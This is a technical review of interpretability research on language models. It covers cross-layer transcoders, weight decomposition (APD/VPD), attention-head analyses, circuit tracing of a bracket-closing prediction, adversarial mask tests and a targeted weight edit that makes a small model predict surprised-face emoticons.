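Activations provide some evidence that real layers have a lot in common. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary results from the AI company Anthropic in *Progress on Attention*. They trained SAEs on value vectors, which hold the information that attention heads can move between tokens, from layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active latents as two separate SAEs with the same error. They take this as significant evidence of representations that cross layers. It is weaker evidence of computations that cross layers, because the joint SAE would also need fewer active latents if layer 10 simply contained much of the same information as layer 4.

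More recent results on cross-layer transcoders are modest. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced layers of an image model with both kinds of transcoder. The two kinds classified images about equally well. Both stayed close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. The cross-layer kind had the advantage of showing how much each earlier layer contributed to each later one.

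*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes the total number of active latents at 360 per token and lets the number in each layer vary, instead of giving every layer the same share. It measures the fraction of the input tokens' influence on the prediction that passes only through latents, avoiding uninterpretable error terms. On 100 prompts, using a shared total raised this fraction by 0.04. That makes the diagrams more complete, but it doesn't test whether the latents take their inputs from the same places as the network does.

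### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues tested APD on tasks that share neurons, first within one layer and then across two. The one-layer network, also discussed under feature splitting, receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and must return x + ReLU(x) for each. A residual connection carries the inputs directly to the output, which supplies the x, so the network's 50 neurons have to compute the 100 ReLUs. Each input enters along a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and its output is read off along the same direction.

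Fifty neurons could compute 50 of the functions perfectly, one each, and leave the rest uncomputed. The trained network performed better on average than this simple solution and spread each function over several neurons. It seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation.

APD produced one component for each function. To check these components, the strength of a given input's effect on each neuron was multiplied by the strength of that neuron's effect on the matching output. The component for each input used the same neurons as the original network did for that input, but its weights were somewhat too small.

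Next the researchers set input 42 to 1 and removed half of the components at random, repeating this 10,000 times. In one set of runs they always kept the component for input 42, and in the other they always removed it. Removing only unrelated components barely changed the shape of the output, while removing the relevant one damaged it a lot. The same held for inputs drawn from the training data. This test resembles VPD's "any combination" condition, except that the researchers applied it after training and tried only random combinations.

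The separation wasn't perfect. The errors fell into two clusters even when the relevant components stayed in place, because some components also partly computed a second function. Removing one of these components caused errors only when the second function's input was present.

For the two-layer version, Braun and colleagues put 25 neurons in each layer and kept the task the same. They gave APD 200 components, expecting about half to drop out. The learned components used neurons in both layers, and most matched one function each. APD can therefore produce a component that crosses layers without any adjustment. But more components handled two functions than in the one-layer case, and some functions needed several components.

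### Whether fifty neurons really compute a hundred functions

In June 2025, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* argued that the network beats the simple solution in a different way. The input directions are random, and two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 0.03. When input 7 is present, the shortcut therefore leaks a little of it into the other 99 outputs. The correct answers don't include these leaks, so the neurons can reduce the error by cancelling them.

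Without the shortcut, the neurons' target for output i is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\sum_{j}M_{ij}\,x_j$$

where M is a fixed matrix that describes the leaks to be cancelled. The second term is linear, so the neurons can earn part of their score without computing any extra ReLUs.

The simple solution has an average squared error of about 0.083 per function when its input is present, because it ignores half of the ReLUs and each ignored ReLU has an average error of 1/6. The trained network had an error of about 0.06. In the critique's experiments, the network did no better than the simple solution when M was set to zero, and its advantage grew as M increased. When a network trained with the leaks was trained further without them, its error immediately rose to the level of the simple solution or above.

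Braun and colleagues had suspected something unusual, and chose the term "compressed computation" because they couldn't establish that the network was performing computation in superposition, which depends on inputs being rare.

The ablation results are still correct, since removing the component for input 42 does damage output 42. But the experiment was meant to test APD against a known answer, and we no longer know the answer. If much of what the neurons do is cancel a linear leak, they may well work as a group. That would fit SPD's later finding that the 50 pieces of the output matrix nearly always act together. The critique examined only the one-layer network, but the two-layer one has the same random directions and shortcut, so it probably has the same problem. The results still show that APD can build components across layers, but they give little evidence that these are the right components.

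A better test uses a network without the shortcut, trained on the fourth power of each error instead of the square, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. This network no longer ignores half of the functions and learns all 100 about equally well. It assigns each input a code of five to seven neurons, and several codes share each neuron. The right decomposition of this network is largely known.

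### One pair of pieces in several attention heads

Attention heads raise the same problem within a single layer. A head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it could take information from. The dot product of the query and a key is the attention score for that key's token. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, which determine how much the head takes from each token. Separate value and output matrices determine what the head takes and where that information goes.

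In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one matrix holds the query weights of all the heads in a layer, and another holds all the key weights. A rank-one piece of the query matrix therefore has a single reading direction and a writing direction with a section for each head, so VPD doesn't need a special procedure to find pieces that span heads.

The attention score splits into pairs of these pieces. For head h, with the query at position t and the key at position t′, it is

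$$Z^h_{t,t'}=\sum_{c,c'}(\varphi_t\cdot v_{Q,c})\,\big(u^h_{Q,c}\cdot R_{\tau}\,u^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(v_{K,c'}\cdot\varphi_{t'})$$

Here φ is the residual stream, v is a piece's reading direction and uʰ is the part of its writing direction that belongs to head h. The matrix R rotates the keys by an amount that depends on τ, the distance between the two tokens. The first factor measures how strongly the current token activates the query piece, and the last measures how strongly the earlier token activates the key piece. The middle factor measures how well the two pieces match in this head at this distance.

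Only the middle factor depends on the head. Suppose the reading is 2 for the current token and 3 for the earlier one. If the pieces match with a strength of 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 1.2 to the second's. In layer 1, VPD kept 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, so at most 720 pairs account for nearly all the scores.

Several of the layer's heads attend to recent tokens. Head 1 does so most, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that query piece 316 and key piece 329, which have the largest weights, produce this pattern. In head 1 and several others, the two pieces match strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones.

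Most query and key pieces have some weight in every head, but Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that their computations span heads. A query piece and a key piece can both have plenty of weight in a head without affecting its attention scores. For example, if the query piece writes (1, 0) and the key piece writes (0, 1), their dot product is zero. Even a nonzero product has no effect if it adds the same amount to the scores of all earlier tokens, because the softmax then produces the same shares as before.

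So they removed pieces and measured the change in attention. Removing query piece 316 sharply reduced average attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been high, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference to the average. When they subtracted only the 316–329 pair's contribution from the scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been strong or moderate. The second test is more specific because query piece 316 also works with other key pieces.

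For example, it and key piece 119 together direct attention to the last boundary in the text. Key piece 119 responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. Head 2 attends only to very recent boundaries, while head 4 attends many tokens back.

This is good evidence that one pair of weight pieces controls similar behaviour in several heads. It is weaker evidence that mechanisms are parts used on only some inputs, since query piece 316 matters at 96.7% of positions and key piece 329 at 99.8%. These pieces aren't specialised in the way a bracket-closing mechanism would be.

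In a third case, query piece 308 responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. One key piece responds to "it", and another responds mostly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together they help the model recognise phrases such as "there is" and "it seems". The detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Most of its activity is in head 3, with a little in head 5, so VPD doesn't spread every behaviour over the whole layer.

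A model may use several heads to look at the same token because each head can read only a small part of the residual stream, so several heads can move more information than one. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the heads read mostly separate parts of the stream when they attend to recent tokens, which fits this explanation. But they describe the pattern as weak, and the overlaps were close to those of random matrices.

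### Splitting up what the heads move

Activation-based methods can also analyse several heads together, most simply by training an SAE on a whole attention layer's output, after the heads' contributions have been summed. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) used such SAEs to distinguish induction heads, which continue a phrase by finding an earlier occurrence of it, that had seemed redundant. Some specialised in long matches and others in short ones. The SAE describes the information the layer writes to a token's position, but not why the heads attended to the tokens they did.

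Jermyn and colleagues built a more detailed replacement, the multitoken transcoder. Each latent reads a direction at one token, sends its signal to other tokens along a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes a direction there. They then trained a version that limited each latent to one head. At the same error, this version typically needed two to four times as many active latents, and its latents more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

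Some loss was inevitable, because a latent that can use any mixture of heads can also use just one. The size of the loss is still decent evidence that computations are spread over several heads, and this evidence came from activations. But these transcoders take their attention patterns from the model, so they can't explain how the patterns arise.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the attention patterns as well. Their method, Lorsa, replaces the original heads with many small ones that each read one direction and write one direction, and it activates only a few at each token. For the 12 heads in a layer of Pythia-160M, they used about 6,000 small heads, with 64 active at a time. About a quarter of the small heads drew on more than one original head. One of these, which predicts "you" when a phrase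 recurs, drew almost equally on two.

Researchers found small heads for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. When the model reads "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and one to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Examining the original heads one at a time would not reveal this.

Lorsa is less successful at separating the queries and keys. He et al. found that accuracy dropped when they gave the small heads simpler queries and keys. 64 small heads in Pythia, and 128 in Llama, had to share one set of query and key weights, so it isn't clear that each head can be understood alone. Most of the small heads never became active. The method also handles one layer at a time, so a computation split between two attention layers would still appear as two separate pieces.

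### Explaining where the heads look

Transcoder-based explanations of language models usually took attention patterns as given. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the standard replacement model freezes these patterns, so it doesn't explain how the model routes information. Sometimes the routing is the main thing to explain. If a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to option B, for example, we want to know why it attended to that option.

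Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, dealt with this by splitting the attention score into pairs of SAE features:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,\big(f_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,f_j\big)+\text{constants and errors}$$

The feature directions f come from an SAE trained on the residual stream, and a and b are the features' strengths at the query and key tokens. VPD takes apart the same product by splitting only the weights, whereas Kamath and colleagues split only the activations. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection between features, so they can follow one influence through several heads.

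The researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model than the one VPD decomposed. In one example, the text mentions an Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" in the attention computation only, the model gave another typical aunt's name instead. They had to do this in 3–10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending to "Sally". When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many.

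A second example is harder to explain as a simple search for a word. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends to "banana" if the stated property fits, and another group attends to it if the property doesn't fit. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries reduced the first group's attention to "banana", increased the second group's, and changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. These interventions were made on a production model, and no VPD result about attention is as elaborate.

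The method explains the attention scores, but attention also depends on how the scores at different tokens compete, and a researcher still has to find the important competitors by hand. In some cases, the SAE's errors also hide the next step. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that the model attends to a feature for "correct answer", but could not trace how the model determined which answer was correct.

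An SAE feature is also not necessarily a good unit for attention, because SAEs are trained without regard to queries and keys. Query-key transcoders address this with one dictionary for queries and another for keys, trained together to reproduce the attention pattern. A learned mask can then remove most of the feature pairs. Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which each query feature could interact with only one key feature. They couldn't match the original patterns well with a reasonably small number of active features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match they did get. They suspect that one direction per feature is too few for queries and keys, and Lorsa's difficulties suggest the same.

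*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into small subspaces that people can interpret. A head gives a high score when the query and the key line up within one of these subspaces. Because a subspace can include several directions, the method suits features that need more than one dimension. It describes how queries and keys match, but finding which heads do a job together takes a further step.

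The newest tools combine these approaches. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring such dictionaries, now produces attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that contain both transcoder latents and Lorsa heads. For each Lorsa head, the graph lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. The research group OpenMOSS trained the dictionaries and released them in April 2026. It calls the combination a complete replacement model. The combination covers both attention and the MLP layers, but it is still a substitute for the network, and its Lorsa heads share queries and keys.

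Another option is to change the network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues a model's training so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. In one example, five heads then accounted for 80% of the measured influence, compared with more than forty in the original. To reach 90%, the retrained model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads than GPT-2 and 16 times fewer pairs of tokens. This retraining could be very useful to anyone who can choose which model to deploy, but it doesn't explain how the original model spread the computation over more than forty heads.

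The two ways of splitting the attention score probably have opposite strengths. Attention to the previous token is hard to explain with SAE features, because the pieces responsible are active almost everywhere and depend on distance. A sparse dictionary is likely to leave much of their effect in the constant terms, and Kamath and colleagues leave the role of position to future work. VPD handles this case well, but its published examples involve position, punctuation and common verbs in a small model, and nothing as specific as an aunt's name.

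## From features to circuits: how a small language model closes a bracket

Most predictions take several rounds of attention, with layers of neurons in between. A list of features shows which parts of the network are active, but to explain a prediction we also need to know how each set of parts produces the next.

Suppose one feature stands for mathematical text and another for an open bracket. Both feed a neuron that computes ReLU(m + b − 1), where m and b are the strengths of the two features, and the neuron pushes the model towards closing the bracket. In mathematical text (m = 1), raising b from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's value by 1. In other text (m = 0), the same change has no effect. So the connection from "open bracket" to "close the bracket" has no single strength. In a real model, a feature usually involves many neurons. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda warned that circuits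 built from SAE features either become intractably large or fail to separate what holds on one input from what holds in general. They proposed transcoders as a remedy.

A transcoder bypasses the neurons. Its latents read and write fixed directions, so the direct connection from one latent to a later one is the dot product of the first latent's writing direction and the second's reading direction, which is the same on every input. But nothing in the training keeps the number of connections small. Even random directions overlap slightly, so each latent has at least a faint connection to almost every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that the fixed connections between their latents were mostly hard to understand, partly because of this interference. The main exception was the addition of small numbers, where most of the remaining connections made sense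 once they kept only the latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums.

Transcoders get fixed connections by replacing the network's neurons with a different function. VPD keeps the neurons and splits the network's own matrices into subcomponents. Because these subcomponents feed the original neurons, their connections aren't fixed, and the problem with ReLU(m + b − 1) applies again.

### The model and its parts

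Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. Each layer has a six-head attention block and an MLP, which has 3,072 neurons, an input matrix and an output matrix. About 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters are outside the embeddings. The researchers trained the model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and then decomposed the six matrices in each layer but not the embeddings.

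The 38,912 subcomponents started out evenly divided among the layers, but the 9,972 that stayed in use did not end up that way:

| Layer | In use | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 45 |
| 1 | 848 | 19 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 50 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205 |

With about 205 subcomponents active per token, even a four-token prompt has about 800, most of which are irrelevant to any one prediction. To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the subcomponents and search for a new set of causal importances. This time only the chosen token has to stay probable, and a penalty pushes every importance towards zero. An adversary tests the result by switching the supposedly idle subcomponents on and off, as in VPD's own training. The subcomponents that survive become the nodes of an attribution graph.

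### Following the bracket

The prompt is "< u , v", and the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 as the next token. To make this prediction, the model must have information at the position of "v" about the bracket three tokens earlier. The graph for this prediction has 158 parts, and the researchers traced the main routes through it by hand.

Layer 1 makes the first transfer, from "<" to "v". Query piece 316 and key pieces 329 and 119 produce the attention from "v" to "<". The same pieces direct attention to recent tokens and to punctuation in any text, but the information moved here is specific to brackets. Of the eight value pieces at "<", three respond mainly to angle brackets, and most of the others respond to wider classes of brackets and punctuation. One of the five output pieces at "v" is active mainly while a left angle bracket is still open.

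Layer 2 makes a more specific transfer. Its two query pieces at "v" match key pieces at "<" that respond to opening brackets and quotation marks. The query pieces receive strong positive input from layer 1's attention, among other sources, so the second transfer depends partly on the result of the first. The information then passes through the MLPs of layers 2 and 3, where subcomponents 1560 in layer 2 and 1414 in layer 3 have the largest direct effects on ">".

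The researchers checked this account by removing parts from the original model:

| Removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| MLP piece 1414 (layer 3) | 0.158 |
| MLP piece 1560 (layer 2) | 0.243 |
| Both MLP pieces | 0.046 |
| Layer 1 attention outputs at "v" | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 attention outputs at "v" | 0.020 |
| Layer 3 attention outputs at "v", except one | 0.498 |

Without the two MLP pieces, the model shifts to other closing symbols such as ")". It still predicts that something will close, but not specifically an angle bracket. Removing the layer 2 attention outputs has a similar effect, raising the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. Removing the layer 1 outputs does more damage. The top prediction becomes the end-of-text marker, with a probability of only 0.056, so the model seems to lose the information that a bracket is open.

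Layer 3's attention matters much less. The exception in the table's last row is an output piece that behaves like a constant and affects many later parts. Removing it ruins the prediction, probably because it sets the usual size of the activations rather than because it carries information about brackets.

The graph also suggested that the model might try to close the bracket straight after "u", because none of the queries seemed to require a comma before the current token. The researchers tested this and found that ">" is the top prediction there, with a probability of 0.119. It is not the top prediction after the comma, where closing the bracket would be wrong.

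The removals support the main steps of this fairly detailed account, but it covers only one prediction on one short prompt. Parts of it also rest on people reading examples and deciding what a subcomponent responds to. Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't work out what one of the five layer 1 output subcomponents does. They were struck by how many of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use deal with closing brackets and similar symbols, and suggest that this may be one of the few tasks simple enough for such a small model to do well.

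### Why fourteen parts are not enough

If the search omits the adversary and scales every part by its importance, a much smaller graph of 14 parts is enough to predict ">" correctly. Its main route runs from "<" through layer 2's attention to the same two MLP pieces. But the prediction fails completely once the adversary can switch the other parts back on.

A made-up case with three parts shows how this can happen. Part A adds 3 to the score for ">", part B adds 4 to the score for ")", and part C subtracts 4 from the score for ")". If these are the only two possible tokens, the softmax gives:

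| Parts switched on | Score for ">" | Score for ")" | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A and B | 3 | 4 | 0.27 |
| A and C | 3 | −4 | 0.999 |

A search without an adversary keeps only A, because switching everything else off also removes the competition from B. But in the full network B is active, and the prediction depends on C to cancel it. An adversary exposes this by switching on B without C, so the search has to keep C too. The last row shows how a pruned network can be more confident than the original.

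Both effects appear in the real model. Bushnaq and colleagues studied the prompt "The princess lost", to which the model adds "her" with a probability of 0.586. A graph of six parts raises this to 0.895. Four of the parts use layer 3's attention to carry the information that "princess" is female, and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. Under adversarial masks, the same six parts give "her" a probability below 0.0005. The graph found with the adversary has 150 parts and gives 0.443, still below the original 0.586, so even this graph leaves something out.

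The bracket graph shows this more directly. Removing the layer 1 attention outputs from the original model cuts the probability of ">" to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-part graph cuts it to 0.021 under adversarial masks. But if every part is scaled by its importance instead, the same removal leaves the probability at about 1.000, and layer 1's attention looks irrelevant.

Small graphs are still useful. The six-part graph contains almost exactly the strongest links of the two main routes in the 150-part graph, and it also works when "lady" replaces "princess". A similar six-part graph for "The prince lost" makes the model predict "his" even on the princess prompt, which suggests that the model predicts the male pronoun unless something overrides it. But a small graph shows only what is sufficient when the rest of the network is off. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that much earlier research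 on circuits has the same weakness, because those researchers also searched for masks without testing them against an adversary.

The larger number, too, depends partly on the search settings. The adversary took only four steps at a time, and the researchers chose how heavily to penalise each part. A longer search would probably keep more parts, while a stronger penalty would probably keep fewer.

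### How closely the parts reproduce the model

The quality of any such graph depends on the underlying decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues measured prediction loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The original model's loss is 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 6.7%. They also converted each loss into pretraining compute recovered. A figure of 27% means the masked model predicts as well as the original did after 27% of its training.

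| Parts switched on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column looks worse than the middle one because loss falls very slowly late in training, so a gap of 0.01 can correspond to a large share of the compute. Even at a loss of 3.02, the typical probability is 4.9%, and text generated by the masked models mostly resembles the original's.

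The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found comes from GPT-4, where replacing a single layer with an SAE of 16 million latents recovered 10% of the compute. VPD recovered 8–27% while decomposing all four layers of its model. This is encouraging, but the two models differ greatly, and the measure also depends on how long each model was trained relative to its size.

Under adversarial masks, the KL divergence rises from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 40.2 after 320, with the largest increase between 80 steps (3.84) and 160 (25.3). A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of about 8. By 160 steps, the adversary has therefore made the model confidently wrong, using only parts that are supposed to be idle.

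The adversary had to use one set of masks for a batch of 128 texts, so it couldn't tailor them to the quirks of a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the remaining weakness may be harmless if none of the removals people actually make causes problems. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology will remove the parts that matter for biology, and this choice is very unlikely to match the adversary's.

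I think this is reasonable for editing a model, but less so for explaining it. The researchers don't know whether this decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of the whole network, though they suspect much greater robustness is possible.

Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. It takes the activations from every layer as input and, unlike the language model, can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. Researchers can use the masks to test its predictions without understanding how it works, but it adds a lot of computation to decomposing a larger model.

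### A comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how much the loss rose when they replaced all four MLPs with transcoders, and when they replaced them with VPD's active subcomponents. With the usual training for each method, the loss rose less with VPD for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or total active parameters.

However, this test measures the final output, and the researchers had trained only VPD on that. When they trained the transcoders on it too, VPD's clear advantage disappeared. With 16 latents active per layer, the best single-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

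The new transcoders had a different weakness. During training, each one can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. If a transcoder had really learned what its MLP does, this choice should make little difference. In fact it made a very large one:

| Method | Rise in loss, same inputs as in training | Rise in loss, the other kind |
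|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders trained on inputs with errors had apparently learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which helps match the output but is unrelated to how the original MLPs work. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, raising the loss by 0.13–0.19 when they replaced a single MLP and by 0.56–0.99 when they replaced all four.

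VPD's stability supports the claim that its parts stay closer to the original computation. But VPD also trains on many different masks, including some that resemble both kinds of input. The comparison did not include transcoders trained on a mixture of the two, which might also have been more stable.

On an odd-one-out test like the one Cao and colleagues ran, VPD's parts did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than latents trained on the final output, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. So for this small model, VPD's advantage is mainly faithfulness, and its parts are not clearly easier to interpret.

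### Circuit tracing in larger models

The best-known method for building circuits from activations works at quite a different scale. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the largest version | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
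| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |

When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The match rate would presumably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers chose prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is an unreliable basis for explaining how the original works.

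They therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation (a rescaling of the activations) at the values these had in the original. They also add an error term to each layer, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there. The outputs now match exactly on that prompt, but only because of the corrections. For a source latent s and a target latent t, the strength of the arrow between them is

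$$A_{s\rightarrow t}=a_s\,w_{s\rightarrow t}$$

where a_s is the source's activation and w is the total strength of all the direct routes between them. If the source has activation 2 and the connection is 1.5, the arrow is 3. The arrows into a latent, including those from error terms, add up exactly to its input.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main routes, one from each of the last three words of the name. Latents for each word activate other latents that promote its first letter in the right position, and these lead to latents that promote "DAG". Such graphs are large even for short prompts, so the researchers prune them, typically removing about nine tenths of the nodes.

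The error terms are gaps in the explanation, because they have arrows leading out but none leading in. On one test prompt, 61% of the influence on the output ran from the input tokens through latents alone, compared with 37% for single-layer transcoders. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

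Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement model may work differently from the original. They changed latents in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. On a prompt about capital cities, single-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, while the cross-layer version showed a shorter route. The shorter route makes the graph easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model really does use this repeated reinforcement.

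Circuit tracing also has trouble with the kind of suppression that made the 14-part graph misleading. Haiku has latents that lead it to say it can't answer, and latents for familiar people and facts switch them off. The suppressed latents don't appear in the graph because they are inactive, even though the model answers partly because they are off. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about real and invented people. An adversary that switches idle parts back on tests for suppression automatically, but nobody has used one on a model of Haiku's size.

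Work in 2026 has reduced the computation needed for circuit tracing and extended it to other kinds of model. *CLT-Forge* trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight graphics processors. On GPT-2 and this Llama model, about 80% of the influence ran through latents alone. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same frozen attention and error terms, and keeps only the 7,500 most influential latents so that the graph fits in memory. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses single-layer transcoders to apply the approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images as well as text.

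*DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in models that generate images, and its results show how much the number of active latents can depend on the sparsity penalty. With the same penalty setting, transcoders for the image part of FLUX.1 used 137–584 latents at a time, while those for Stable Diffusion 3.5 used 867–2,986. The Stable Diffusion latents had activations about ten times smaller, so the penalty on them was weaker. Those transcoders were more accurate, but the resulting explanations were much larger.

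Researchers who work with activations have also become more interested in connections. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary finding that a latent's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. Knowing which texts activate a latent is apparently not enough to tell what it does.

### What the arrows leave out

The arrows in VPD's graphs have a similar formula to those in circuit tracing:

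$$\text{attr}(c'\rightarrow c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'}$$

Here, a is how strongly a subcomponent responds to the current activations, and g is its causal importance. The derivative measures how much a small change in the source would change the target. The star means that the derivative counts only direct effects, not those that pass through other subcomponents.

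Suppose two subcomponents send the values p and q to a neuron that computes ReLU(p + q − 3). If both values are 2, the neuron's value is 1 and each arrow has a strength of 2. But removing either subcomponent lowers the neuron's value by only 1, because it can't fall below zero. If p is 4 and q is 0, the neuron's value is again 1, but the arrows' strengths are 4 and 0. Neither pair of strengths shows how the neuron computes its value, so nobody could use them to work out its value when p and q are both 3.

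Like APD's gradient estimates, the arrows can also understate a source's effect when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token. The arrow is then close to zero, even though removing the source completely might redirect the attention.

Circuit tracing avoids the first problem within its replacement model, where a latent's value can be calculated from the arrows into it and its activation threshold. But this calculation describes the transcoder, with frozen attention and unexplained error terms. VPD's graphs concern the network's actual weights, but they reduce each interaction to a number valid for only one input.

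Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not explained the network's computational graph, which would mean giving an account of every step that someone could run in place of the model. An attribution graph can't be run, because it shows how much each part influenced the next without giving the function that connects them. To write down that function for the bracket, someone would have to work out how the subcomponents combine at each MLP neuron. The researchers have started this work, and their early results suggest that the combinations are simpler than they could have been. They suspect that this is a side effect of VPD's training, since it would be hard to make many parts removable if they all interacted, but they call the evidence far from definitive.

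## Editing one behaviour in the weights, and what activation methods offer in practice

Another way to test an explanation of a network is to use it to change the network. If a subcomponent does one job, rewriting it should change one behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as a practical reason for decomposing weights, since even a correct finding about a transcoder doesn't show which of the original weights to alter.

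### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

The small language model that closed the bracket also has to complete emoticons, such as ":)" or "XD". Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make it always predict "o" after an emoticon's first character, as in the surprised face ":o". The edit has to depend on whether a colon starts an emoticon, because predicting "o" after every colon would ruin the model's predictions on ordinary text.

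They found six subcomponents in layer 2's MLP output matrix that respond to the first characters of emoticons and respond weakly or not at all to the same characters elsewhere. They chose one of these, number 2359. On an activation vector x, its reading is vᵀx. The edit keeps the reading direction v and replaces the writing direction u:

$$W'=W-\Big(u+\alpha\frac{e_o}{\lVert e_o\rVert}\Big)v^{\top}$$

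Here e_o is the direction in the residual stream that raises the model's score for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. Multiplying out the bracket shows that the edit subtracts the old subcomponent, uvᵀ, and adds a new one that reads v and writes −α times the unit vector for "o".

The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's reading, vᵀx, is negative when it fires. Suppose vᵀx is −2 at the start of an emoticon and α is 3. The new subcomponent then writes (−3) × (−2) = 6 units in the direction of "o", so "o" becomes more likely. With a plus sign, it would write −6 units and make "o" less likely. The sign of the reading is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged.

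Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects as the KL divergence between the edited model's predictions and the original's. They measured this separately for the 20 tokens on either side of a token where the subcomponent is causally important, and for tokens from the whole dataset where the subcomponent isn't causally important.

The edit is likely to have some side effects because the new subcomponent writes something whenever its reading isn't exactly zero. A stray reading of 0.1 on an unrelated token, for example, still adds −0.3 units of "o". VPD's training doesn't prevent this, because it only shrinks or removes idle subcomponents, while the edit gives one of them a new and possibly much larger effect. Layer 3 also processes the added vector before the model makes its prediction, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this may cause some of the side effects.

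### The comparison with trained adapters

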